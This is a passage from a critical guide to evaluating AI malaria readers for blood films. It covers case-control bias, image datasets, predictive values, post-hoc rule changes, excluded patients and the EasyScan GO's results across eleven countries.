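The Sudanese studies used a case–control design, in which researchers choose patients by an existing test result. They enrolled people until they had 100 who had tested positive by routine microscopy and 90 who had tested negative. The usual alternative is to enrol everyone with suspected malaria in order of arrival, as in Kumasi.

In the worst version of the design, researchers compare definite cases from a hospital ward with healthy volunteers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes such patients as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the healthiest of the healthy. For malaria, this leaves out the people in between, who are harder to diagnose: patients with very few parasites and patients with a fever from some other illness.

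The same article cites a review of 184 diagnostic studies in which case–control designs overestimated performance threefold. That does not mean that sensitivity tripled. The measure is the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing by three gives 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. A threefold exaggeration of the ratio can therefore add about six percentage points to each measure.

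No such comparison exists for AI malaria readers, but one exists for chikungunya, another tropical infection. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pooled results for tests that detect IgM, an early antibody. Case–control studies gave a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 99.3%. Studies that enrolled at least some patients without regard to a known result gave 83.2% and 96.1%, so the false positive rate was over five times as high. The two groups of studies also used different tests, which may explain part of the gap. For tests that detect IgG, a later antibody, specificity fell by about five points but sensitivity hardly changed.

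Case–control studies are useful early in the development of a diagnostic test. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* explains that researchers use them at this stage because they can be small. If 5% of a clinic's patients have malaria, a team that enrols everyone needs 2,000 people to find 100 infections, while a case–control team needs only 200 people, 100 of them infected. If the diagnostic does poorly in this easier study, the team can also avoid paying for a harder one.

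*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* argues that researchers can also improve the design by drawing both cases and controls from a single group of people suspected of having the disease. The miLab researchers in Sudan defend their study on these grounds. All their patients had a fever or had had one in the previous 48 hours, so the controls were ill people of the kind a clinic has to diagnose.

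That removes the problem of healthy controls, but patients still entered the study as cases only if a microscopist had seen parasites on their films. An AI system that reads films should find those infections fairly easily. Infections that microscopy missed could enter only as controls, and the researchers had limited the number of controls to 90.

Malaria Screener's sensitivity against PCR was 89.6%, because it flagged all 40 microscopy-positive patients but only three of the eight whose infections microscopy had missed. If a fifth of the fever patients at an ordinary clinic were positive by microscopy, 1,000 patients would include 200 positives and 800 negatives. If eight in every 45 of the negatives were infected, as in the study, there would be another 142 infections. The app would find all of the 200 and about 53 of the 142, or 253 of 342 infections, so its sensitivity would be 74% rather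 than 89.6%.

The app's sensitivity falls by about 16 points here only because the ratio of the two kinds of patient is different. Researchers who use a nested design can make this correction themselves if they record how many patients the clinic called positive and negative during enrolment.

### Where the public images come from

Most developers don't choose the patients, because they download images that someone else collected. *An interactive mindmap of blood film images for automated malaria diagnosis* (Isewon, Adegoke and colleagues, 2025) lists 71 image collections from papers published between 2014 and 2024. It gives no number of patients for 42 of them. Only 12 of the 71 collections came from Africa, although sub-Saharan Africa has 95% of malaria deaths, according to WHO figures cited by Addae and colleagues.

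About 20 of the collections are free to download. The table lists some of the main ones. Its details come from Isewon and colleagues and, for the Lausanne images, from *MalariAI* (2026). The second row comes from *Diagnosing Malaria Patients with Plasmodium falciparum and vivax Using Deep Learning*, which introduced PVF-Net.

| Source of the blood | Film | Species | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chittagong, Bangladesh (NIH single cells) | Thin | *P. falciparum* | 150 infected, 50 healthy |
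| Chittagong, same hospital (NLM photographs) | Thick | *P. falciparum*, *P. vivax* | 350, infected and uninfected |
| Lausanne, Switzerland (MP-IDB) | Thin | Four species, but 90% of infected cells are *P. falciparum* | 17 |
| Brazil and Southeast Asia (BBBC041) | Thin | *P. vivax* | Not reported |
| Ibadan, Nigeria | Thick | *P. falciparum* | 299 |
| Kampala, Uganda | Thick | *P. falciparum* | 133 |
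| Two clinics near Khartoum, Sudan | Both | *P. falciparum*, *P. vivax* | 190 |
| Two hospitals in Kano, Nigeria | Thin | Not reported | 100 |

Most papers use images from one hospital in Chittagong, which also supplied all of PVF-Net's training images. When Yu and colleagues tested Malaria Screener in Sudan, they found many more specks of stain that looked like parasites than in the training images, and they blame these specks for most of the software's false alarms.

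The hospital's location can also be misleading, because collections from Switzerland, Spain, Finland and France consist largely of films from travellers and migrants infected elsewhere. These patients often have no immunity and may fall ill at parasite densities that cause few symptoms in lifelong residents of malarial areas.

Developers can find African images. Nine of the free collections in the inventory come from Africa, and one of the hospitals in Kano is a children's hospital. *Blood smear imagery dataset for malaria parasite detection* (Lufyagila, Mgawe and Sam, 2024) added photographs from five health centres in the Tanga region of Tanzania. *MORPHA* (Igwezeke et al., 2026) used 2,747 phone photographs from Uganda to test whether a network trained on other images would still work there.

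Some gaps are harder to fill. *P. ovale* and *P. malariae* are scarce, and the 17 patients in the Lausanne collection are too few to show how well a system recognizes four species. The inventory lists no free collection from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more malaria deaths than any country except Nigeria. It also has no column for age, symptoms or parasite density, and Isewon and colleagues note that researchers often left out essential information about their images. A developer who tests on a collection without this information cannot say which patients the score applies to.

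### A pooled figure from ten studies

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic*, Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues (2026) searched five databases, found 554 records and kept the ten studies that met their criteria, which included testing on clinical samples. The studies had 6,754 patients in total. The pooled sensitivity was 89.2% (95% interval 83.7% to 93.1%) and the pooled specificity was 89.7% (81.2% to 94.6%). These figures are more realistic than the 99% that papers report for single cells.

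The figures still come from an odd mixture of patients. Faratisha and colleagues used QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for judging diagnostic studies, partly to assess whether the patients resembled those who would take the test in practice. They rated the concern that patients did not as high in three of the ten studies and unclear in two. About a quarter of the 6,754 patients came from Britain, the United States and Spain, where malaria does not normally spread. The total also counts 55 slides from a WHO examination set as patients. The review includes both Sudanese studies, so it probably counts the same 190 or so people twice.

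The abstract also wrongly gives 87.7% and 91.4% as the pooled results, when they are the figures for the studies that used microscopy as the reference standard. Faratisha and colleagues claim that AI was more accurate than PCR, but their analysis cannot show this because it treats PCR as correct and counts every disagreement as an AI error. They also equate the pooled result with WHO level 2, which is unjustified because the patients' infections were mostly heavier than those in the examination.

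Pooling also hides differences between systems. The ten studies cover a phone app, several automated microscopes and both kinds of film, so the pooled sensitivity of 89.2% doesn't describe any one device in a particular clinic. A single device's results can also vary widely. In *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, the miLab had a specificity of 89.4% against thin-film microscopy. Against PCR, its specificity was 66.7% in Sudan in 2020 and 99.0% in Kumasi in 2024 and 2025. Some of that improvement may come from newer software, since the version used in Sudan could not yet tell species apart.

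### What a positive result means where malaria is rare

Suppose a system really has the pooled sensitivity and specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients with fever, of whom 5% have malaria. It finds about 45 of the 50 infections, but also calls about 98 of the 950 uninfected patients positive. Only 45 of the 143 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of 31%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is over 99%.

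| Share of patients infected | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 89% |
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 5% | 31% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

The high negative predictive values are less impressive than they look, because when 5% of patients are infected, a clinician who tells every patient they don't have malaria is right 95% of the time.

Case–control studies give especially misleading predictive values because the researchers decide what share of the patients is infected. In the Sudanese miLab study, PCR confirmed malaria in 102 of the 128 patients the device flagged, a positive predictive value of 80%. At a clinic where 5% of patients are infected, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 13%. When an operator reviewed the flagged images, specificity rose from 66.7% to 96.2%, and the positive predictive value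 at that clinic would be about 55%.

A system with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if someone checks its positive results. With the pooled figures, a microscopist would examine 143 films instead of 1,000, but nobody would recheck the films of the five infected patients the system missed. If nobody checked the positive results, two of every three patients treated for malaria would have some other illness.

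The share of infected patients can change within a year at a single clinic. Malaria near Khartoum has two seasons, one during the short rains and one when farmers irrigate their plantations, so a positive result is more likely to be correct in those months than in the rest of the year. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true if patients who come outside those seasons have lighter infections.

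### What the patient table should show

A paper that reports accuracy for patients should include a table describing them. It should give:

- how patients entered the study, and, if the researchers chose them by an earlier result, how many positive and negative patients the clinic saw during the same period
- the number infected and uninfected according to the reference standard, and how many of the uninfected had a fever
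- the number of infected patients in each density band, with at least one band below 200 p/µL, and how many the system found in each
- the same counts for each species and for mixed infections
- the ages of the patients, with separate results for children under five
- the number with severe disease and the number who had recently taken antimalarial drugs, or a statement that the researchers excluded them
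- the country, the type of clinic and the months of enrolment
- the results of routine microscopy or a rapid test on the same patients

Counts are more useful than percentages because readers can use them to recalculate sensitivity for their own mix of patients, as with PVF-Net above. Counts also show when a group is too small to support a conclusion. If a system finds all ten infected children under five in a study, its measured sensitivity in that group is 100%, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is 69%.

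## Check what was fixed before the test and what was left out

A study can enrol a realistic mix of patients and still overstate a system's accuracy if the researchers adjust the system after seeing its results or leave out the patients it can't handle. Yu and colleagues' test of Malaria Screener in Sudan is a useful example because they published the app's results both before and after such an adjustment.

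### How Malaria Screener reached a diagnosis

Yu and colleagues enrolled 190 patients, 95 at each of two clinics north of Khartoum. To test a patient, a microscopist attached a phone to the eyepiece of an ordinary microscope and moved the slide from field to field while the app photographed and analysed it. The app took about 15 thick-film photographs per patient.

The researchers used slides from one clinic, Gezira Slanj, to choose the decision threshold that gave the highest patient-level accuracy. They then tested the app with that threshold on patients from the other clinic, Alsororab. Keeping the two groups apart was good practice because the best threshold for one group partly fits chance differences in that group, so the app's score on the same patients would usually be too high.

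The app gave every suspected parasite a confidence score and averaged these scores twice, first within each photograph and then across the photographs:

photograph's score = sum of the scores of its suspected parasites ÷ number of suspected parasites

patient's score = sum of the photographs' scores ÷ number of photographs

If the patient's score exceeded the threshold, the result was positive.

Averaging the scores discards the number of suspected parasites. Suppose the app flags 300 objects in a heavily infected patient's photographs and four parasite-like specks of stain in an uninfected patient's, and gives every one a score of 0.8. Both patients get the same average, although a count would tell them apart. Averaging can only work if specks get clearly lower scores than parasites, and the Sudanese films had many specks that were hard for the network to distinguish from parasites.

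Averaging can also hide an infection. If a photograph contains ten parasites with scores of 0.95 and 90 specks with scores of 0.5, its average is only 0.545. An uninfected patient whose photograph shows only a few specks, each scoring 0.6, would rank higher. The formula also fails when blood is so clean that a photograph has no suspected parasites, because there are no scores to average. Yu and colleagues do not explain what the app does with such photographs.

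With this threshold, the app was 74.1% accurate on 85 patients at Alsororab. It detected every infection but correctly gave a negative result to only about half of the uninfected patients. The threshold may have been poor, since Gezira Slanj had only 21 patients with *P. falciparum* alone. The researchers do not report the app's accuracy at Gezira Slanj, so readers can't tell how much it fell between the two clinics.

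### From 74.1% to 91.8% on the same patients

After the study, Yu and colleagues tried another way of turning the scores into a diagnosis. They counted the suspected parasites and called a patient positive if the count exceeded a limit.

| Rule for the patient's result | Infected patients found, of 40 | Uninfected patients cleared, of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, chosen before the test | 40 (100%) | 23 (51.1%) | 74.1% |
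| Number of suspected parasites, tried afterwards | 37 (92.5%) | 41 (91.1%) | 91.8% |

Counting missed three infections but cleared 18 more uninfected patients. By the WHO cut-offs, the app went from level 3 to level 1.

The 91.8% is a hypothesis that needs a test on new patients. The researchers looked for another rule because the original had done badly on these 85 people. They would have had little reason to look if it had done well, so a second attempt could only replace the first result with a better one. They also don't report which patients they used to choose the limit. If they used the 85 test patients, they fitted the limit to the specks on those patients' films. If they used the Gezira Slanj slides, the figure is more trustworthy, but they still chose the rule after seeing the first result.

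Trying several rules on the same patients and reporting only the best result can overstate accuracy. As a rough calculation, suppose ten rules are each truly right for 80% of patients. In a sample of 85, chance typically moves a rule's measured accuracy by about four points either way. If the rules made their errors independently, the best of the ten would appear to be right for about 87% of patients on average. Rules that use the same scores from the same patients share many errors, so the real increase would be smaller.

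Yu and colleagues describe only one alternative rule, and it classified 15 more patients correctly, which is too large a gain to be explained by a lucky choice. They also give a good argument for it that does not depend on the 85 patients. Averaging ignores the number of suspected parasites, which is far lower in uninfected people. Microscopists and the EasyScan GO both rely on a count for the same reason. The researchers call the analysis a "post-study experiment", report the 74.1% first, and published the score of every object from Alsororab so that others can try their own rules. Counting is probably better than averaging, but its accuracy on new patients could well be several points below 91.8%.

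A new test would also have to fix how much blood the app examines. In Sudan, the researchers set it to continue until it had detected at least 1,000 white cells, but its default is 200. At 200, each patient's photographs would contain about a fifth as many specks and parasites, so a limit chosen in Sudan would miss many infections unless the developers converted it into a count per white cell.

Two later studies in Accra, Ghana, might have shown whether the new rule works. Obeng, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a smartphone-based malaria screener in detecting malaria*, tested the app on 304 people with sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of the red blood cells. The app found 17 of the 19 infections that PCR detected, but it flagged 93 of the 285 uninfected people, a specificity of 67.4%. Microscopy and a rapid test also found 17 infections, with no false positives. In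 *Diagnostic Accuracy of the National Library of Medicine (NLM) Screener Application*, the app's specificity among blood donors was about 60%.

Both teams downloaded the app and used its default settings, but neither reports the app's version or how it calculated a patient's result. The app's specificity was closer to the original 51.1% than to 91.1%. Either the app still averaged its scores or the counting rule did badly in Ghana, and the published details aren't enough to tell which.

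### New software on stored photographs

The developers trained PVF-Net, the newer algorithm, and set its thresholds on images from Bangladesh, without using any Sudanese data. Yu and colleagues then ran it on the stored photographs from both Sudanese clinics. It was right for 157 of 189 patients (83.1%), with a specificity of 78.9%. Against PCR, its accuracy was 81.0%.

The 83.1% is lower than the 91.8% but better evidence of what to expect at another clinic, because none of the Sudanese patients influenced the thresholds. PVF-Net also averages its confidence scores, with separate thresholds for *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax*, so averaging can't be the only reason for Malaria Screener's poor specificity. A network that gives specks lower scores can partly make up for averaging.

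PVF-Net's test was still a post-study experiment, because the team developed the algorithm after the field study. What developers learn from a failure can shape the next design even if they never train on the test images. Microscopists had also chosen the fields and taken the photographs while using the older app, so the experiment tested how well PVF-Net reads images, not the rest of the procedure. The experiment also doesn't show how much better PVF-Net is than Malaria Screener, because the 189 patients came from two clinics and included people with *P. vivax*.

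Running new software on old images is reasonable if the developers had already fixed everything that affects the result. Staff in the eleven-country study of the EasyScan GO used version 1.11.6 of the software, then analysed the saved images again with version 1.15.17b after the study ended. Das and colleagues report the newer version's results. The developers had fixed the thresholds for both versions beforehand and had used no samples or interim results from the study sites for training or tuning.

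### Patients and slides left out

Yu and colleagues left the ten *P. vivax* patients at Alsororab out of the app's test. If the app had missed all ten, its sensitivity would have been 80% instead of 100%, and its accuracy 66.3%, below the cut-off for level 3. If it had flagged all ten, its accuracy would have been 76.8%. It is fair to test a tool on the species it was made for, but the researchers could have run it on those ten patients too and reported the results separately. The PVF-Net test left out only one patient, who had both species. Including them would have put the accuracy between 82.6% and 83.2%.

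Researchers also remove unreadable slides, which are common in ordinary clinics. For *Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis*, a study in Peru, outside experts rechecked 70 slides and judged 59 adequate. Sixteen had flawed thick films, mostly with too little blood, and deteriorating stain had made three useless. At one clinic, 13 of 34 slides had too little blood, compared with 4 of 33 at the other.

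An automated device can also fail to produce a result. In *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, researchers in Spain ran 400 blood samples from travellers and migrants through the miLab. Fifty runs ended in an error or an incomplete result. The researchers left these runs out of every calculation, but the table includes them.

| Samples, by PCR | miLab positive | miLab negative | No result | All |
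|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 179 | 106 | 44 | 329 |
| Uninfected | 3 | 62 | 6 | 71 |

The researchers calculated sensitivity from the infected samples that gave a result:

179 ÷ (179 + 106) = 62.8%

If the device had to produce a correct result for every infected sample, its sensitivity would be

179 ÷ 329 = 54.4%

Specificity would fall in the same way, from 95.4% to 87.3%. Both sensitivities are low mainly because PCR detected many infections that microscopists also missed because they were too light to see. The correction depends only on the share of infected samples that gave no result. If a tenth of infected patients got no result, a reported sensitivity of 95% would drop to 85.5%.

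Counting every failed run as a missed infection is strict, because staff who see an error message can repeat the test or use a rapid test, while nothing alerts them to a false negative. The Spanish samples had also spent up to five days in transit, and the researchers suspect that blood cells broke down on the way, which would be less of a problem with fresh blood. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity with and without the failures, along with the results of any repeat tests.

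Readers can sometimes find missing participants by adding up the counts. The Ghanaian donor study enrolled 300 people, but the four counts for the app in its results table add up to 295. Its abstract gives a sensitivity of 38.9% (7 of 18 infections) and its table gives 43.8% (7 of 16). The researchers do not explain the difference. Perhaps the app gave no result for five donors and the abstract counts them as negative.

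Some researchers exclude patients whose reference tests disagree. In *Embedded-deep-learning-based sample-to-answer device for on-site malaria diagnosis*, Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested the miLab on 555 patients with fever in Malawi. Several of the researchers work for Noul, which makes the device. They excluded 67 patients for whom a rapid test, a local microscopist and an expert did not all agree. The device matched the reference for 92.2% of the other 488.

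This gave Bae and colleagues a more reliable reference standard, but it also removed the patients who were hardest to diagnose. The paper lists the miLab's results for these 67 patients. If microscopy was right for all of them, the miLab was right for 47, or 70%, and its accuracy for all 555 patients would be 89.5%. This calculation uses the expert's reading in the 13 cases where the expert and the local microscopist are known to have differed.

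### Results that an operator has corrected

Researchers can also raise a score by letting someone check the system's answers. *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* reports results with and without this help for 190 patients in Sudan. In automated mode, every patient the device flagged as "suspected" counted as positive. In corrected mode, an operator looked at the device's pictures of the suspected cells and decided whether the patient was positive, without knowing the microscopy or PCR results. PCR, the reference standard, found 112 infected patients and 78 uninfected ones.

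| Method | Infections found, of 112 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 78 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miLab, automated | 102 | 91.1% | 26 | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| miLab, corrected by operator | 101 | 90.2% | 3 | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| Expert microscopy | 100 | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 93.7% |

The researchers give the corrected accuracy as 96.0%, but their own counts (176 of 190 patients) make it 92.6%.

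The operators reversed 24 of the 128 suspected results. Of these, 23 were false alarms and one was a real infection. They did not review the 62 negative results, which included ten infected patients, so their corrections could not raise the sensitivity.

A clinic with someone who can recognize parasites would use the corrected mode, in which that person reviews the suspected cells the miLab displays. There the device would be about as accurate as expert microscopy and would save the staff from preparing, staining and searching the film. But automated readers are most attractive to health posts without a microscopist, and those would have to rely on the automated mode, in which a third of uninfected patients tested positive. The researchers conclude that the version they tested needed expert intervention.

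The corrected figures probably also depend on the reviewer. The Sudanese operators had online training on the device, but the researchers do not describe the operators' skill in microscopy. Routine microscopists at the same clinics did exactly as well as the expert, so they may have been unusually good. The workload also matters, because at a clinic where 5% of fever patients have malaria, the automated mode would flag about 360 of every 1,000 patients for review.

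In other miLab studies the two modes are harder to separate. The Spanish researchers concluded that the device was as sensitive as conventional microscopy "without the need for expert microscopists". But it had marked 63 of the 400 samples "review needed", and an expert had settled each one. Counting all 63 as positive, as the Sudanese team would have done in automated mode, would have raised the sensitivity from 62.8% to 67.0% and lowered the specificity from 95.4% to 56.9%.

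The 92.2% accuracy from Malawi does not include users' review of the device's results. The device flagged 131 of the 488 patients for users to check, 33 of them uninfected, but Bae and colleagues do not report how accurate the diagnoses were after those checks. A perfect reviewer would have raised accuracy to 99.0%, because the five infections that the device had called negative would still have been missed.

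The mode used in the Kumasi study is unclear. Addae and colleagues write that expert microscopists confirm the device's results with a viewing program, but also that operators have little opportunity to correct its mistakes. Human review, as well as newer software, may therefore explain why the device's specificity was so much higher there than in Sudan.

### What to fix beforehand and what to report

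Before the first test patient, the developers should lock every part of the system that can change a result:

- the software version
- the score at which an object counts as a parasite
- the rule that turns object scores into a patient's result, and its threshold
- the amount of blood the system must examine
- what happens when a film is unreadable or a run fails

Researchers can adapt a threshold to local slides using separate patients, as Yu and colleagues did at Gezira Slanj. If they improve the software during the study, they should finish the study with the locked version, run the new one on the stored images and publish both results. The locked version's score remains the main result, and the new version needs its own test on new patients.

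The researchers should then register the protocol publicly, in enough detail that nobody can choose between results later. ClinicalTrials.gov posted the entry for the Sudanese miLab study on 22 September 2020, shortly before the first patients enrolled in October (reproduced on the website Syfrah, 2020). The entry names sensitivity and specificity against PCR as a main outcome, but gives no software version, threshold, reading mode or rule for deciding the patient's result, so the researchers could have reported a specificity of either 66.7% or 96.2% and still followed it. The published paper makes the automated mode the primary analysis, but a reader can't confirm from the registry that the researchers decided this in advance.

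The published results should account for everyone who enrolled. For each reason for exclusion, the researchers should report how many patients were excluded and how many of them were infected according to the reference standard. Failed runs should have their own column, as in the table of Spanish results above. If the system can produce an answer for an excluded patient, such as someone infected with a species it was not designed for, the researchers should publish that answer too.

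Automated and assisted results need separate tables with the same patients in both. For the assisted results, the researchers should also report:

- who reviewed the images, and how well that person reads films without the device
- how many patients and how many objects the reviewer examined
- whether the reviewer saw the negative results as well as the positive ones
- how many of the system's answers the reviewer changed, and how many of those changes were wrong

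## Check the results at new sites: EasyScan GO in eleven countries

A system can do much worse at a new clinic, even if its developers locked its software and thresholds before the test, because the blood films there look different from the training images. The best-documented example is the EasyScan GO. The US company Intellectual Ventures developed its software and an earlier prototype, the Autoscope, and the developers were among the researchers in every trial of the two devices described here. *Evaluation of an automated microscope using machine learning* (Rees-Channer, Bachman and colleagues, 2023) describes the fifth trial, on travellers returning to London, and compares it with the other four.

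Both devices classify a patient as positive when the count of suspected parasites per white cell exceeds a fixed threshold. The table shows how well they detected malaria in each trial. Two of the trials have separate rows for places with better and worse films.

| Trial | Reference standard | Infected / uninfected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand and Indonesia, 2016–17 | Microscopy | 170 / 623 | 89% | 97% |
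| Peru, San Juan clinic, 2016 | PCR | 123 / 177 | 72% | 85% |
| Peru, Santa Clara clinic, 2016 | PCR | 151 / 249 | 52% | 70% |
| WHO slide set | Slide bank's answers | 15 / 20 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Eleven countries, sites with good slides, 2018–19 | Microscopy | 585 / 879 | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| Eleven countries, other sites, 2018–19 | Microscopy | 344 / 344 | 94.2% | 51.5% |
| London, returning travellers | Microscopy | 113 / 1,089 | 88% | 89% |

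The low sensitivities in Peru are partly due to the stricter reference standard, PCR. The specificities, which range from 51.5% to 100%, are easier to compare.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Peru

The 97% specificity in Thailand and Indonesia was measured partly at a Thai site where, according to Das and colleagues, the developers had already tried an earlier version of the device in 2014 and 2015. The device missed infections below 50 parasites/µL, and 30% of its parasite counts fell within 25% of the microscopists' counts.

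The Peruvian trial tested the Autoscope on 700 patients with fever at two clinics near Iquitos, in the Amazon. At San Juan, the larger clinic, the Autoscope found 72% of infections and expert microscopists found 68%, but the Autoscope also flagged 15% of uninfected patients, while the microscopists flagged none. At Santa Clara, the Autoscope found only 52% of infections and flagged 30% of uninfected patients. The microscopists found even fewer infections there (42%), but flagged only 3% of uninfected patients.

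*Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis* attributes much of the difference to blood spread too thinly on the slides. The Autoscope photographed a fixed area of 2.5 square millimetres, which the developers expected to hold at least 0.1 µL of blood, or about 600 white cells. In San Juan, 84% of slides met this requirement, compared with only 39% in Santa Clara. With less blood, chance has a larger effect on the count, so a few extra specks can push an uninfected patient over the threshold. A microscopist who sees too few white cells examines more fields.

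The researchers also read every slide on two Autoscopes, one at the clinic and one in a city laboratory. The two devices disagreed on 16% of San Juan's slides and 42% of Santa Clara's. Clinic technicians and the city's expert microscopists, reading the same slides, agreed on 99% at San Juan and 97% at Santa Clara. At Santa Clara, the Autoscope correctly identified the species in only 2 of the 52 *P. falciparum* infections, compared with 16 for the microscopists.

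Later papers by Das and colleagues and by Rees-Channer and colleagues overstate the trial's results by giving only San Juan's sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 85%. Across both clinics, sensitivity was about 61% and specificity about 76%. San Juan's figures fairly show how the device works on films that suit it, but a health ministry can't know in advance whether its clinics resemble San Juan or Santa Clara.

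### The level 1 result on the WHO slides

The EasyScan GO got 33 of 35 slides right on the detection part of the WHO examination, which put it in level 1, the level for accuracy of 90% or higher. With so few slides, the 95% confidence interval for its 94.3% accuracy runs from about 81% to 98%. A device with a true accuracy of 85% would still reach level 1 on such a set about one time in five.

The device read all 20 uninfected slides as negative, so both errors were missed infections. It missed two of the seven light *P. falciparum* infections, with 112 and 175 p/µL. Those seven were the slides that matched the examination's intended difficulty. The device found all eight infections with other or mixed species, but most of those were much heavier than intended. If it had found only five in seven of those as well, it would have scored about 88%, or level 2.

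Horning and colleagues argue that the heavier infections probably made no difference, because the large forms of the other species are easier to tell from debris even at low densities. The eleven-country study gives this some support, since the device found 96.5% of *P. vivax* infections and 87.9% of *P. falciparum* infections, but that comparison does not adjust for parasite density.

The test slides also came from a laboratory that had helped to tune the device, a research institute in the Philippines. The developers used none of the institute's slides to train the networks, but they used 48 other slides from the institute, along with slides from elsewhere, to tune the step that turns object counts into a diagnosis. This is a legitimate way to prepare a device for a known laboratory, and the developers finished it before they saw the test slides. However, the 100% specificity came from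 a laboratory whose stain and debris had already influenced the thresholds.

The device also took more time and examined more blood than a human candidate. It spent 54 minutes per slide, compared with the ten minutes WHO allows, and scanned about 8,000 white cells on an average thick film. Horning and colleagues later re-analysed only the equivalent of the 100 fields a microscopist reads on each film. The detection results did not change, but the parasite counts ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 times the original ones.

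### The same software in eleven countries

Das and colleagues then evaluated the same version of the software on 2,250 slides from Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Cambodia, the Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Nepal, Senegal, South Africa, Thailand and Uganda. Microscopists had found parasites on 969 of them. Sensitivity was 91.1%, slightly higher than on the WHO slides. Specificity was 75.6%, although the developers had chosen thresholds that gave 90% on slides from the places that supplied training data.

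An expert in Bangkok had checked a sample of each site's slides for debris, staining and thickness, and the researchers used these checks to divide the sites into two tiers. Specificity was 85.1% at the sites with better slides and 51.5% at the others. The lower-tier sites supplied 28% of the uninfected slides but 167 of the roughly 298 false alarms. Even in the upper tier, specificity was five points below the target.

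These figures leave out 98 slides for which the device gave no valid result. If those count as errors, sensitivity drops to 87.3% and specificity to 72.2%.

Das and colleagues describe the results as performance at "new sites in new countries" because none of the study sites had supplied training slides. However, not all of the countries were new, since Horning and colleagues' list of training slides includes some from Thailand, Kenya and Cambodia. The results are still the best evidence available on how the device performs on unfamiliar films, but it could perform worse in an entirely new country.

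Light infections were difficult here too. The device found 57.1% of those below 200 p/µL, 90.2% of those between 200 and 2,000, and at least 94.6% in each heavier group. (The paper's discussion also mentions a sensitivity as low as 40% below 200 p/µL, without explaining the difference.)

Only 23% of EasyScan GO's parasite counts were within 25% of the microscopists' counts. That is poor, but even a perfect device might come that close to a single expert's count only about a third of the time. Counts of the same slide also varied. A second reading on the same device could be up to three times higher or lower than the first, and a reading on a second device could differ by a factor of about eight.

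### How debris becomes a diagnosis

The software allows for a certain number of false alarms on every film, which Das and colleagues call the noise floor. A film with much more debris than the developers expected exceeds this floor even if it contains no parasites.

In the earlier worked example, the system's false alarms averaged 100 per microlitre with a standard deviation of 40, and a threshold of 151 gave it a specificity of 90%. If a new clinic's films have 50% more debris, raising the average to 150 and the standard deviation to 60, about half of its uninfected patients will exceed the threshold. Specificity will drop to 51%, even though the network may recognize parasites as well as before.

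To guard against this, the software already checked each thick film for very large numbers of parasite-like specks and could adjust its thresholds if it found them. The 51.5% at the weaker sites shows that this check was not enough.

Debris also explains why the device was more sensitive at the sites with bad slides (94.2%) than at those with good ones (89.1%). If debris alone makes the device call 48.5% of uninfected films positive, it should do the same for about 48.5% of infected films, even when the device recognizes no parasites. The device's ability to find parasites can therefore be judged only on the other 51.5%. All the infections it missed, 5.8% of the total, would be on those films, so it missed about 11% of the infections there. The same calculation gives about 13% for the better sites, so the apparent gain in sensitivity almost disappears.

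This matters most for light infections. With a false-alarm rate of 24.4%, debris alone would have made about a quarter of the films below 200 p/µL test positive. On the remaining films, the device would have found only about 43% of infections, rather than 57%. These estimates assume that infected and uninfected films are equally dirty.

Das and colleagues report that expert microscopists could read the poor slides accurately, but the study could not measure the experts' mistakes because it used their readings as the reference standard. The Peruvian trial is more informative because it used PCR. On Santa Clara's thin films, the trial's experts missed more than half of the infections but hardly ever mistook debris for parasites.

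People can read uneven films because they don't apply one fixed count to every film. A microscopist who notices that a film is dirty or oddly coloured looks for a cleaner area and becomes more suspicious of small dark dots. *Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis* adds that microscopists may know the clinic and the technician who prepared the film. In the WHO test, the EasyScan GO rejected a thin film because its background was too dark to focus on, but a person could still read it. Das and colleagues suggest that because uneven slides cause human readers little trouble, clinics have had less reason to make them uniform.

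### Level 2 for detection and level 4 for false alarms

Das and colleagues graded the device on WHO's scale for research microscopists, which scores sensitivity and false positives separately. Its sensitivity of 89% at the better sites is level 2. It wrongly flagged 14.9% of uninfected slides at those sites and 24.4% overall. Both rates are level 4, because the limit for level 3 is 10%. Its parasite counts are also level 4.

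WHO's general quality manual combines the two kinds of error into the share of all slides read correctly. EasyScan GO read 82.3% of the slides correctly, which is level 2, with 43% of them infected. If only 10% had been infected, it would have read about 77% correctly, which is level 3.

A grade based on sensitivity alone can be higher when slides are poor. The 94.2% sensitivity at the weaker sites would qualify for level 1, although nearly half of the uninfected patients there tested positive. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is more informative for a clinic. If a fifth of fever patients have malaria, it would be about 60% at a site with good slides and about 33% at one with poor slides.

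### Returning travellers in London

The London trial shows how the EasyScan GO performs when a specialist laboratory prepares the blood films. Rees-Channer and colleagues used leftover blood from 1,202 travellers at two hospitals. Microscopists found parasites in 113 of them. The device found 99 of the 113, but it also flagged 122 of the 1,089 whom the microscopists called negative, so more than half of its positive results were wrong when judged against microscopy.

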